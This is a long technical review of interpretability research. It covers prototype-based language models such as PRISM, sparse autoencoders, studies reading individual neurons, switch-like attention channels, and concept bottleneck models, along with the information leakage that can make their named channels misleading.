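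Clustering made the prototypes far more specific while barely raising perplexity, and the mild setting gave most of the benefit. In one story about a cake, the prototype that contributed most without clustering favoured "tiger", "gorilla", "child" and "dancer", while the top one with clustering favoured "cake", "pastry", "batter" and "dessert", which are easy to name as a group. The number of prototypes mattered less, and its effect was inconsistent, with 512 doing slightly better than 1,024.

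The number of active prototypes had the largest effect. In a story about a dragon, cutting from 16 active prototypes to 8 replaced a vague main contributor ("story", "bird", "and", "new") with one for "dragon", "knight", "king" and "sword". Allowing only a few active units is a kind of narrowness, so this is evidence that narrowness can help. But when fewer prototypes were active and they were more specific, the model also relied more on the remainder, which bypasses the prototypes. Removing the remainder raised perplexity by a factor of 2.6 with eight active prototypes and by only 1.2 with 64.

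Removing the prototypes and keeping only the remainder was much more damaging, raising the standard model's perplexity more than 3,000-fold. Perplexity rose almost as much, about 2,800-fold, in the version without clustering, so the result is not strong evidence that the model uses its readable parts. In both versions the prototypes make up most of the final vector, and removing most of a vector is destructive whether or not it is readable.

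### Adding prototypes to a finished model

PRISM's extra terms could reveal structure that any language model has, or they could create it. To test this, Ley and colleagues took an ordinary model trained on the same stories, froze its layers, and trained prototypes and a new output step on top. In some runs they also trained a small adapter that could adjust the final vector.

Perplexity hardly changed, and the added prototypes supplied between 60% and 72% of the support for the correct token, compared with 94% in a PRISM model trained from the start. But they were much further from the data, with an average similarity to the nearest token of at most 0.47, compared with 0.99 in the PRISM model. An ordinary model's final vectors evidently aren't close to a small set of prototypes, and training has to move them there.

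Other measurements are consistent with this. When Ley and colleagues trained a model from scratch without the clustering terms, only 7% of token pairs had no active prototype in common. The clustering terms raised this to 27%. They also made tokens with similar final vectors 37% more likely than random pairs to share a prototype, whereas without them there was practically no difference. The comparison with the frozen model isn't entirely fair, because its layers could not adapt to the prototypes. Continuing to train the whole model might close much of the gap.

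### Suppressing and boosting prototypes

An edit to a PRISM prototype has an effect only if the remainder stays fixed. If the model recalculated the remainder after someone deleted a prototype, the remainder would grow by exactly the missing amount and the output would stay the same. Ley and colleagues therefore make their edits directly to the token scores, adding

$$\Delta=\alpha\sum_{i\in S}a_i\,Wp_i$$

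for a chosen set of prototypes $S$, where $W$ is the output step. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 would cancel those prototypes' contributions.

In the main experiment they suppressed sexual content. They searched the tokens that each prototype favours for keywords, flagged 86 of 16,384 prototypes, and set $\alpha$ to −5. A language model then judged 50,000 pairs of texts, one written with the change and one without. The average score for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, and the score for text quality stayed at about 1.0. In the 555 pairs where the unedited model had scored 2, the average fell to 0.14, though almost any disturbance would lower scores selected for being at the maximum.

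This result is useful for controlling a model, but it is weaker evidence that the prototypes' names are right. With $\alpha$ at −5, the edit cancels the prototypes and then pushes four times as hard in the opposite direction. Because Ley and colleagues chose prototypes that favour certain words, pushing against them makes those words less likely almost automatically. They stress that the edit isn't a list of banned words, and it acts on each prototype's whole vocabulary. Comparing the edit with a plain penalty on the same keywords would show how much the prototypes add.

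They also trained a small controller that boosts or suppresses active prototypes to improve answers to multiple-choice questions. When asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, the unedited model answered "white light". The controller suppressed a prototype for colours and boosted two for electricity and heat, which changed the answer to the correct one, "heat". Across four tests, accuracy rose by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 when the same method was applied to features of a sparse autoencoder. About half of this advantage came from one test, where the gains were 6.4 and 1.7 points. On another test, the autoencoder did slightly better.

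### PRISM at 1.6 billion parameters

PRISM works at a scale where few other prototype models have been tried. Ley and colleagues trained a version with 1.6 billion parameters, and 32 of 16,384 prototypes active, on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Its perplexity was 16.0, compared with 15.2 for an ordinary model of the same design, and their average scores on seven standard tests were practically the same (49.0 and 48.9). The gap was wider on a second collection of text, where perplexity was 17.9 against 15.5 and PRISM needed five times as much training text to match the ordinary model's test scores. Since nothing in PRISM blocks information, the extra training terms are presumably what make it perform worse.

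Many of the prototypes in the largest model look easy to name. One favours "imaging", "scans" and "microscopy", another favours years such as 1945 and 1941, and a third favours the tokens that follow "San" in city names. Ley and colleagues chose their published examples partly because the favoured tokens visibly matched the training contexts, so the examples don't show what share of the prototype bank is this clear.

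One of them also shows how a label can fail to describe what a prototype represents. Claude called it "psychological concepts" because it makes "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership" more likely. The nearest training contexts all end in phrases such as "aims to build a sense of". The label "words that follow 'a sense of'" would fit at least as well and would lead to different predictions about new text. A PRISM prototype pairs a kind of context with the words likely to come next, and English has few words for such pairs.

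### Wide dictionaries with few active features

A sparse autoencoder has much in common with PRISM's prototype bank, but researchers train it on a model that is already finished. It takes a vector $x$ from inside the model, calculates a long list of feature strengths $f$, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The layer is wider than its input. Ley and colleagues' autoencoder, for example, turns 1,600 numbers into 16,384 features, of which 32 are active at a time. The autoencoder doesn't change the original model, so it can't have caused the model to form any categories. It can only find directions that were already there, or appear to find directions that weren't.

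Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, since many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. A human rater scored the interpretability of neurons and autoencoder features from a one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

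More recent work has made such scores harder to interpret. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the field to neuroscience before an experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They note that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations for untrained networks with random weights. A percentage of nameable features therefore needs to be compared with the percentage found in an untrained network.

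*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reported that individual features also depend on the random seed. Someone who names 16,384 features in one autoencoder therefore can't assume that a second one, trained on the same model with a different seed, would contain them all. The names may describe the features accurately, but how the model is divided into features depends partly on the autoencoder.

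Ley and colleagues' experiments allow a more direct comparison, because PRISM without its clustering terms is essentially a sparse dictionary trained together with the language model. This version also had few active units, but its prototypes were four times less specific than standard PRISM's by the measure in the table, so sparsity alone was not enough to make them as specific. Clustering also made the model's final vectors easier for a separate autoencoder to reconstruct. Replacing those vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions raised perplexity by 30% in PRISM, 39% in PRISM without clustering and 60% in an ordinary model.

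### A new look at ordinary neurons

Each neuron in the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward network takes a single value for each token, which determines how much of one fixed vector the neuron adds to the token's representation. Several studies from late 2026 argue that researchers gave up on these neurons too early.

Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative values count separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped write *Zoom In*, the paper that made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous. Cammarata now thinks that this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according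 to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

On this account, many neurons that seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final set of inputs would find them unrelated.

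Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one concept or three. In 2023, an earlier OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable by its most generous measure. Better models may explain some of the increase to 90%, but tools and standards also changed. Differences in scoring could easily be larger than any effect of a bottleneck.

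Cammarata's experiments with image models come closer to testing narrowness. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same data and size, 99–100% were. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found them all broadly readable. The smaller networks had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

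If the same is true of language models, a narrower layer would have broader concepts but not necessarily clearer ones. The result may not carry over, though, because a language model's layers don't have to match a list of labels that people chose. An image classifier's last layer feeds directly into such labels, so training pushes it strongly toward nameable categories.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a larger language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check. The model is a mixture of experts, and switching off the weakest 92% of activations in its chosen experts raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues agree that some are genuinely polysemantic.

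To name each neuron, AI agents ran experiments on it and wrote a description. A second model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time. The passages in which the neuron didn't fire were random text, so few of them came close to matching the description. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. That is better evidence than accuracy at predicting when the neuron fires, because it connects the description to what the model does with the neuron.

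In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the apostle. "John" doesn't appear in the automatic description of when the neuron fires. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

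That figure is not the share of polysemantic neurons, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different texts without ever contributing two at once. It does suggest that older studies, which mostly examined inputs, underestimated how many neurons have a nameable effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their inputs and effects could steer a model about as well as trained methods. At detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

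Other researchers are less impressed. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

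One reason for that gap is the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with a perfect name for each of those neurons, a person might be unable to follow one prediction. PRISM summarises most of its final step with 32 prototypes, and the Prototype Transformer has 384 in total. Having fewer units to read may be a stronger argument for narrow designs than having more nameable ones, although each unit may then hold more.

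In the same post, inneratom-ai found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective when measured only on the tokens that the router had sent to their expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the inputs beforehand. The post does not report this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The Prototype Transformer's write gate also sorts tokens, so a channel's strongest inputs could look coherent for much the same reason, which would complicate comparing channels.

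### Channels that switch on and off

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (2026) tried to make attention readable without narrowing it. In ordinary self-attention, each token's value vector can contain any numbers. Oskin passes each number through a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1, so it can act as a yes-or-no detector for some feature of the token. The vector keeps its length, and the rest of the network can learn to use the detectors in any way.

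Two penalties make the detectors behave more like switches. For a detector with value $v$, the sparsity penalty is proportional to $v$ and pushes it towards 0. The crispness penalty is proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is largest at one half, so it pushes the value towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Some designs also combine detectors in pairs to represent "A and B" or "A but not B".

Oskin trained these designs at 125 million parameters and called a channel selective if it varied with the text and was within 0.1 of either end of its range on more than half of the tokens. Between 44% and 62% of channels were selective, depending on the design. Oskin named a sample of them from the tokens that activated them most. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half had one clear meaning, and the others were polysemantic. If that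 held for the whole model, roughly a fifth to a third of all channels would have clear names. But the sample came from one middle layer, and one person's reading of the strongest activations is the most lenient test of a name.

More pressure did not always help. The table shows a paired design that covers half the attention heads and a single-detector design that covers all of them. A detector is "on" when its value is above 0.9.

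| Design | Penalties | Detectors on | Selective channels | Constant channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Sparsity | 1.5% | 60% | 32% |
| Paired | Crispness | 19.4% | 44% | 47% |
| Paired | Both | 0.2% | 38% | 58% |
| Single | Sparsity | 3.3% | 44% | 35% |
| Single | Crispness | 5.3% | 46% | 36% |
| Single | Both | 0.1% | 59% | 34% |

An "A and B" channel needs both detectors to be on, so it already fires rarely. With both penalties, the detectors were almost always off and most of the paired channels barely changed with the text. The nameable channels disappeared, and the few paired channels that still varied responded mainly to common function words. Single detectors were on even less often, yet more of them counted as selective than under either penalty alone, so measuring selectivity cannot replace checking whether channels are nameable. An earlier design, which forced each head's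 output to correspond directly to words, failed completely because the channels became constants that reproduced overall word frequencies.

Oskin's ordinary comparison model also had two unconstrained feed-forward units with obvious names. When the model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", one unit promoted superlatives such as "best" and "first", and the other promoted negative words such as "hell" and "crime". In the model with constraints throughout, Oskin found that the words a unit promotes were easier to name than the contexts that activate it, which agrees with Shone and Dunlap's findings on the "John" neuron.

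### Does narrowness cause the names?

Nameable units don't require a narrow channel, since people have found them in models without one. A narrow channel could still make units more nameable, but the published numbers can't show whether it does, because hardly any two studies judged the same thing.

| Units | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Transformer's prototypes | 12 layers, 384 prototypes | GPT-5.1 rated the ten strongest sequences for a shared theme | 7.9 out of 10 (4.0 for random sentences) |
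| PRISM's prototypes | 124 million parameters | Position of the correct token in the active prototypes' rankings | 5.3 to 61.6, depending on training |
| Neurons (Cammarata) | Qwen3-32B | Audits of how many jobs each pole has | About 90% have one main job |
| Neurons (Tigges and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Predicting firing from a description, against random text | 95% correct |
| Attention channels (Oskin) | 125 million parameters | One researcher read the strongest tokens | About half of a selective sample |

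Ranking the rows would be a mistake, because ten sequences could share a theme even if the description fails on everything else, and a neuron with one main function could still be hard to describe precisely. The comparison is also complicated by scale, since the neuron studies used models trained by others that were hundreds of times larger than Oskin's and had seen far more text. If units become cleaner as models grow, a small model with nameable prototypes might owe a good deal to its bottleneck; otherwise, the bottleneck may have added nothing.

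Yordanov and colleagues have most of what is needed for a fair comparison. They trained a LLaMA-style model on the same text as the Prototype Transformer. The same naming procedure could be applied to its neurons and to random directions in both models. They also trained small versions with 16, 32 and 64 channels but compared only their perplexity and speed. If compression produces nameable concepts, names written for the narrower versions should predict new activations better, until there are too few channels. If Cammarata's image results also hold for language models, the names should become broader without becoming more accurate. If the channels hold mixtures of concepts, the names should get worse as the number of channels falls.

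## Concept bottleneck models, whose channels are named in advance

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose a list of concepts before training, label the training data with them, and train one channel to predict each concept. This avoids having to guess what a unit responds to after training and then test the guess. Early versions of the idea were less accurate than ordinary neural networks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that modern networks with named channels could come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones and sometimes match it.

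### From a photograph to concepts to a species

Each training example has an input $x$, a list of concept labels $c$ and an answer $y$. For birds, these are a photograph, attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and the species. The first part of the network, $g$, turns the photograph into one number per concept. The second part, $f$, predicts the species from those numbers alone. Joint training minimises

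$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

The first term penalises wrong species predictions and the second penalises wrong concept predictions, with $\lambda$ setting the weight of the concept term. Koh and colleagues also tried sequential training, where $g$ is trained first and $f$ is then trained on its outputs, and independent training, where they are trained separately and $f$ takes the true concept labels as input.

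"Concept Bottleneck Models" used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled for 112 attributes, and 36,369 knee X-rays, labeled for ten signs that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
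| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The ordinary network has no concept channels, so its attribute error comes from simple classifiers fitted to its activations after training. These classifiers made almost three times as many mistakes as the trained channels, which is a good argument for choosing the concept names before training when labels exist.

Named channels also let a user correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that channel's number and have $f$ predict again. In the bird model, $f$ takes unbounded scores instead of a plain yes or no, so a correction usually sets the channel to the 95th percentile of its scores for "present" or the 5th percentile for "absent". When Koh and colleagues simulated users who corrected some of the model's mistakes, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

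Because the bird attribute labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph the majority label for its species. If most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was. The network could therefore learn to activate the "black wing" channel when it recognizes a crow by its beak, even if the wings are out of sight.

### A channel that is always right about red wings

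A channel can also predict every label correctly and still carry other information. Suppose a dataset contains four equally common species, two of which have red wings.

| Species | Red wing | Output of the "red wing" channel |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.7 |
| C | No | 0.3 |
| D | No | 0.1 |

If outputs above 0.5 mean "red wing", the channel is always correct. Its exact value also identifies the species, and training favors preserving the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 because it helps $f$ tell A from B. In the joint bird model, each concept's loss had a hundredth of the weight of the species loss, so there was little pressure to remove such differences.

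The extra information can make a true correction harmful. If a user confirms that a photograph of species B shows a red wing, the value of the red-wing channel rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its 95th percentile. A model that relies on this channel then changes its answer from B, which is correct, to A.

Leakage can concern the final answer or other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) introduced a measure for each, which compares the information in a channel's output with the information in the true label. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the concept-task measure (CTL) and the inter-concept measure (ICL) in a way that amounts to

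$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\big[\,I(z_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\,\big]_+}{H(y)}$$

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\frac{\big[\,I(z_i;z_j)-I(c_i;c_j)\,\big]_+}{\sqrt{H(z_i)\,H(z_j)}}$$

where $z_i$ is the channel's output, $c_i$ is the true label, and the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. With four equally common species, $H(y)$ is two bits. The true label "red wing" halves the possibilities, so it gives one bit about the species. The channel's output gives two, and the concept-task leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

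For the inter-concept measure, suppose species A and C have hooked beaks and a second channel outputs exactly 1 for a hooked beak and 0 otherwise. Knowing whether a bird has red wings doesn't help predict its beak, so the true labels share no information. But the output of the "red wing" channel identifies the species and therefore the beak, so the two outputs share one bit. Their entropies are two bits and one bit, so the inter-concept leakage is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

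Real outputs are continuous, so researchers must estimate these quantities from samples. Both measures also cover only one channel or one pair at a time, so forty channels that each leak a little could together identify the answer while the average score stayed low.

A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model has no path that bypasses the concepts. Suppose the designers make the "red wing" channel output exactly 0 or 1 and add a second path that carries the species straight to the output. Both leakage scores are then zero, yet the model can ignore the wings and get every answer right. Moreau and colleagues describe this trade-off in existing designs, where a side path absorbs information that might otherwise leak into the concepts but lets part of the prediction bypass them.

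### Penalising everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the flaw to the training objective, which requires each channel to contain its concept but does nothing to keep other information out. In the worst case, a channel could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective.

Their minimal concept bottleneck model puts an information bottleneck on each channel by adding the third term in

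$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_j L_{C_j}+\gamma\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j\mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j\mid c_j)\big)$$

Here $z_j$ is the content of channel $j$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The new term compares the distribution of the channel's content given the photograph with the distribution predicted from the concept label alone. If the two are the same, the photograph has added nothing to the channel beyond the label.

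Almudévar and colleagues use Gaussian distributions, so the term becomes a squared distance to a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to each channel, which blurs small differences. In the bird example, the channel values for species A and B would both move towards 3, and the difference between them would disappear. For a concept with several categories, such as wing colour, each category has its own fixed vector. Almudévar and colleagues compare these vectors to class prototypes, so the designers fix both the prototype and its name before training.

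They tested the model on five sets of images, two of them with precisely known contents. To measure leakage, they chose properties that weren't among the concepts, called nuisances. They trained one classifier to predict a nuisance from the true concept labels and another from the labels plus the channels. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the nuisance the channels removed beyond what the labels explain. MPI3D contains images of simple objects, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. The penalty is the weight $\gamma$.

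| Model | MPI3D nuisance | MPI3D accuracy | CIFAR-10 nuisance | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Birds nuisance | Birds accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Minimal, low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
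| Minimal, high penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The fall from 99.9% to 24.9% on MPI3D is what a working bottleneck should produce. The task is to recognise an object's shape, and the concepts are other properties, such as its colour and size. Knowing that an object is small and blue doesn't help to tell whether it is a cube or a cone. Two other designs, which predict the shape from concept answers rounded to yes or no, reached only 24.2%.

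Nearly all of the ordinary concept bottleneck model's accuracy above that level must therefore have come from leakage. Its channels carried information about shape, although none was named for it. The 28.1% concerns a different nuisance, the object's horizontal position, so the accuracy is the stronger evidence. Every concept model in the comparison predicted the MPI3D concepts with 100% accuracy, so the usual check of whether channels match their names would not have revealed the problem.

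The channels also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, the other dataset with known contents, they removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle, which is irrelevant to the answer. Even the lowest penalty reduced that figure to zero.

The results on photographs are much less clear-cut. The highest penalty lowered the nuisance information on CIFAR-10 only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains difficult with varied images. The low and medium penalties helped with corrections on the bird photographs and on CIFAR-10. In the ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting many concepts could increase the number of wrong answers.

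### A defence of leakage, and a reply

If removing leakage can lower accuracy by 75 percentage points, users may prefer to keep it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. For instance, a list without "scales" can't fully support a classifier that has to recognise reptiles. A model with no leakage would then be inaccurate, and its explanations would still be incomplete because the list lacks a relevant concept.

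Barbiero and colleagues take a position in between. They accept that well-controlled leakage about the task can be useful when concepts are missing, but they think leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out (sufficiency) and each concept's contribution to the answer stays in the part that a correction changes (localisation). To encourage this, the training objective includes an extra term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, which is the task loss after all the concepts are set to their true values. This term penalises poor answers given corrected concepts, so training pushes the model to use them.

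The main test used bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A leaky model had 500 extra unnamed channels, and a non-leaky one had none.

| | Leaky model with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species correct | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Score for detecting concepts (50% is chance) | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five channels with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was only 2.0.

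This shows that the leaky model used the named concepts in a familiar way, but not that they explain its answers. About 26 percentage points of its accuracy came from something other than those concepts, and the five largest weights reveal little about the combined effect of the other 517 channels. The leaky model is probably the better choice for someone who wants a classifier they can correct, but it reveals only part of the reason it chose a species and doesn't indicate how large that part is.

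In reply, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This happens because $f$ learns to interpret concepts and unnamed channels together, including their errors.

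For example, suppose the "red wing" channel wrongly outputs "absent" for every dim photograph of species B. The predictor can learn that "absent" together with "dim" means B. When a user corrects "absent" to "present", the predictor receives a combination that did not occur in training, and its prediction may get worse.

Users rarely correct every concept, so Verghese and colleagues also examined what happens when only some are corrected. They built 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained leaky models on each, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Training with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ made the fully corrected models slightly better than the uncorrected ones. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

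A further training term penalises any single correction that raises the loss. It reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. That share includes orders with very small rises, and 50 corrections give many chances for one. The worst rise averaged only 0.0054 without the term and 0.0004 with it. Still, about half of the orders reached a point where the user would have done better not to correct the model.

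### When the list of concepts is wrong or incomplete

How much a model leaks depends heavily on what its concept list leaves out. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) includes an extreme case, PartImageNet, where 40 concepts have to distinguish 158 classes. A classifier given the true concept labels is only about 12% accurate. "Soft" concept models, which pass on continuous values, reached 71–75%, while "hard" ones, which round each concept to yes or no, reached 9–10%. All of these models detected at least 98% of the concepts correctly. Most of the soft models' accuracy must therefore have come from information that the concept names don't cover.

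The hard models leaked almost no information by the concept-task measure on any of the benchmark's three datasets. On bird photographs they were also about as accurate as the soft models (72–73%, compared with 70–74%), so rounding has little effect on accuracy when the concepts are informative enough.

The benchmark also tested whether a channel responds to the right part of an image. One set of synthetic images replaces a bird's usual attribute with another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases and marked the old one as absent in 50–61%. Alshami and colleagues suspect that the models memorise the full list of attributes for each species. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph the majority attributes of its species, which would encourage such memorisation.

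Another test used Grad-CAM, which estimates which regions of an image influence an output. It placed only 26–40% of a bird concept's evidence inside the annotated body part. A different method gave 53–68%, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The minimal model also did worse here than in its designers' own tests, detecting 72% of the bird concepts instead of about 96%, perhaps because its penalty needs careful tuning.

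With photographs, it is hard to tell whether errors come from the model or from its list of concepts, so Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues built artificial tasks with known rules in *Measuring What Matters* (2026). In one task, a model classifies cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from features such as the shape of their feet. An ordinary network got 88% right. A concept bottleneck model given the concepts from the true rule got 84.5%, which rose to 92.0% after a user corrected uncertain concept predictions.

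The same model reached only 85.7% after corrections when it used a list of concepts that people might draw up after looking at a sample of robots. The list had a concept for each of the six specific types of foot in the sample, but none for "pointy feet". In the test, 40% of the robots had some other type of foot. The correct answer to all six foot concepts was "no" for those robots, which did not show whether their feet were pointy. Although each name on the list was clear, corrections could not supply the missing concept.

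Concept lists chosen by a language model did worse, with accuracy falling from 72.7% to 64.1% after users corrected the uncertain concepts with the dataset's own labels. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each channel's value to yes or no without correcting any of them. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though no answer had changed, so the predictor had evidently been using the exact values, just as it could use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 in the bird example. This test of leakage is useful because it doesn't require estimating mutual information.

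Named channels did very well when the list of concepts was complete. In another task, the model judged whether a filled-in Sudoku grid was valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and together they determine the answer. The model could pass uncertain grids to a person but had to be right on 99% of the rest. At a readable image size, the concept bottleneck model handled 79.8% of the grids without help, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary network.

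### Attaching pictures to the names

A concept label shows a user what a channel should detect, but not what the network uses as evidence for it. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting prototypes between the image and the concepts.

The model splits an image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a portrait. It compares each part with a bank of prototypes, using a dot product and a softmax, much as the Prototype Transformer's write gate does with tokens. Each prototype has a list of concepts, and the part receives the concepts of the prototypes it resembles. The model rounds the concept values to yes or no before predicting the answer, so the predictor can't use small differences in those values.

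Each prototype also has a picture, which a table shows beside the concepts. One row from a model of celebrity portraits pairs a patch of hair with "bangs", "blond hair" and "wavy hair". A concept then explicitly means that some part of the image resembles one of the pictures listed for it. For example, the pictures for "brown hair" show different hairstyles, which suggests that style is irrelevant to the concept.

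Such a table would be misleading if a prototype's vector contained information that its picture didn't show. The model therefore turns each prototype into a picture, turns the picture back into a vector, and uses only the second vector. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real training image.

To test whether the table helps to find errors, Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately labelled 30% of the 3s in a training set of coloured digits as "1" and 30% of the 4s as "8". Some prototypes then showed one digit but had the name of another, a mismatch that is easy to spot in a picture. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their names raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model offers no comparable way to find and repair the error.

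Digits are an easy case because nearly everyone agrees on what a 3 looks like. On the portraits, the model detected concepts less accurately than an ordinary concept bottleneck model (78.5% vs. 81.3%) and was slightly worse at the final task (83.0% vs. 84.0%). Colamonaco and colleagues themselves judged how well the pictures matched the names. Attributes such as "pointy nose" would be a harder test, especially if the judges hadn't seen the names beforehand.

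### Four named channels for text

*ProtoSemImage* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) turns documents into images. The model compresses each token into four numbers, which set the colour of a pixel. Two numbers give the hue, which stands for topic. The third gives the saturation, for sentiment, and the fourth gives the brightness, for emphasis. Each sentence becomes a row of pixels, and each class has a prototype image of the same kind. To classify a document, the model aligns the document's rows with those of each prototype and chooses the class whose prototype is closest.

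Besides compression, the model uses extra training terms, the auxiliary channel losses, to train the hue channels to predict the document's topic and the saturation channel to predict its sentiment. No comparable loss trains the brightness channel to represent emphasis, so its name reflects only the designers' intention. Training also uses all four numbers to predict neighbouring words, so they probably carry a good deal of information besides the factors they are named after, but Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki did not measure this leakage.

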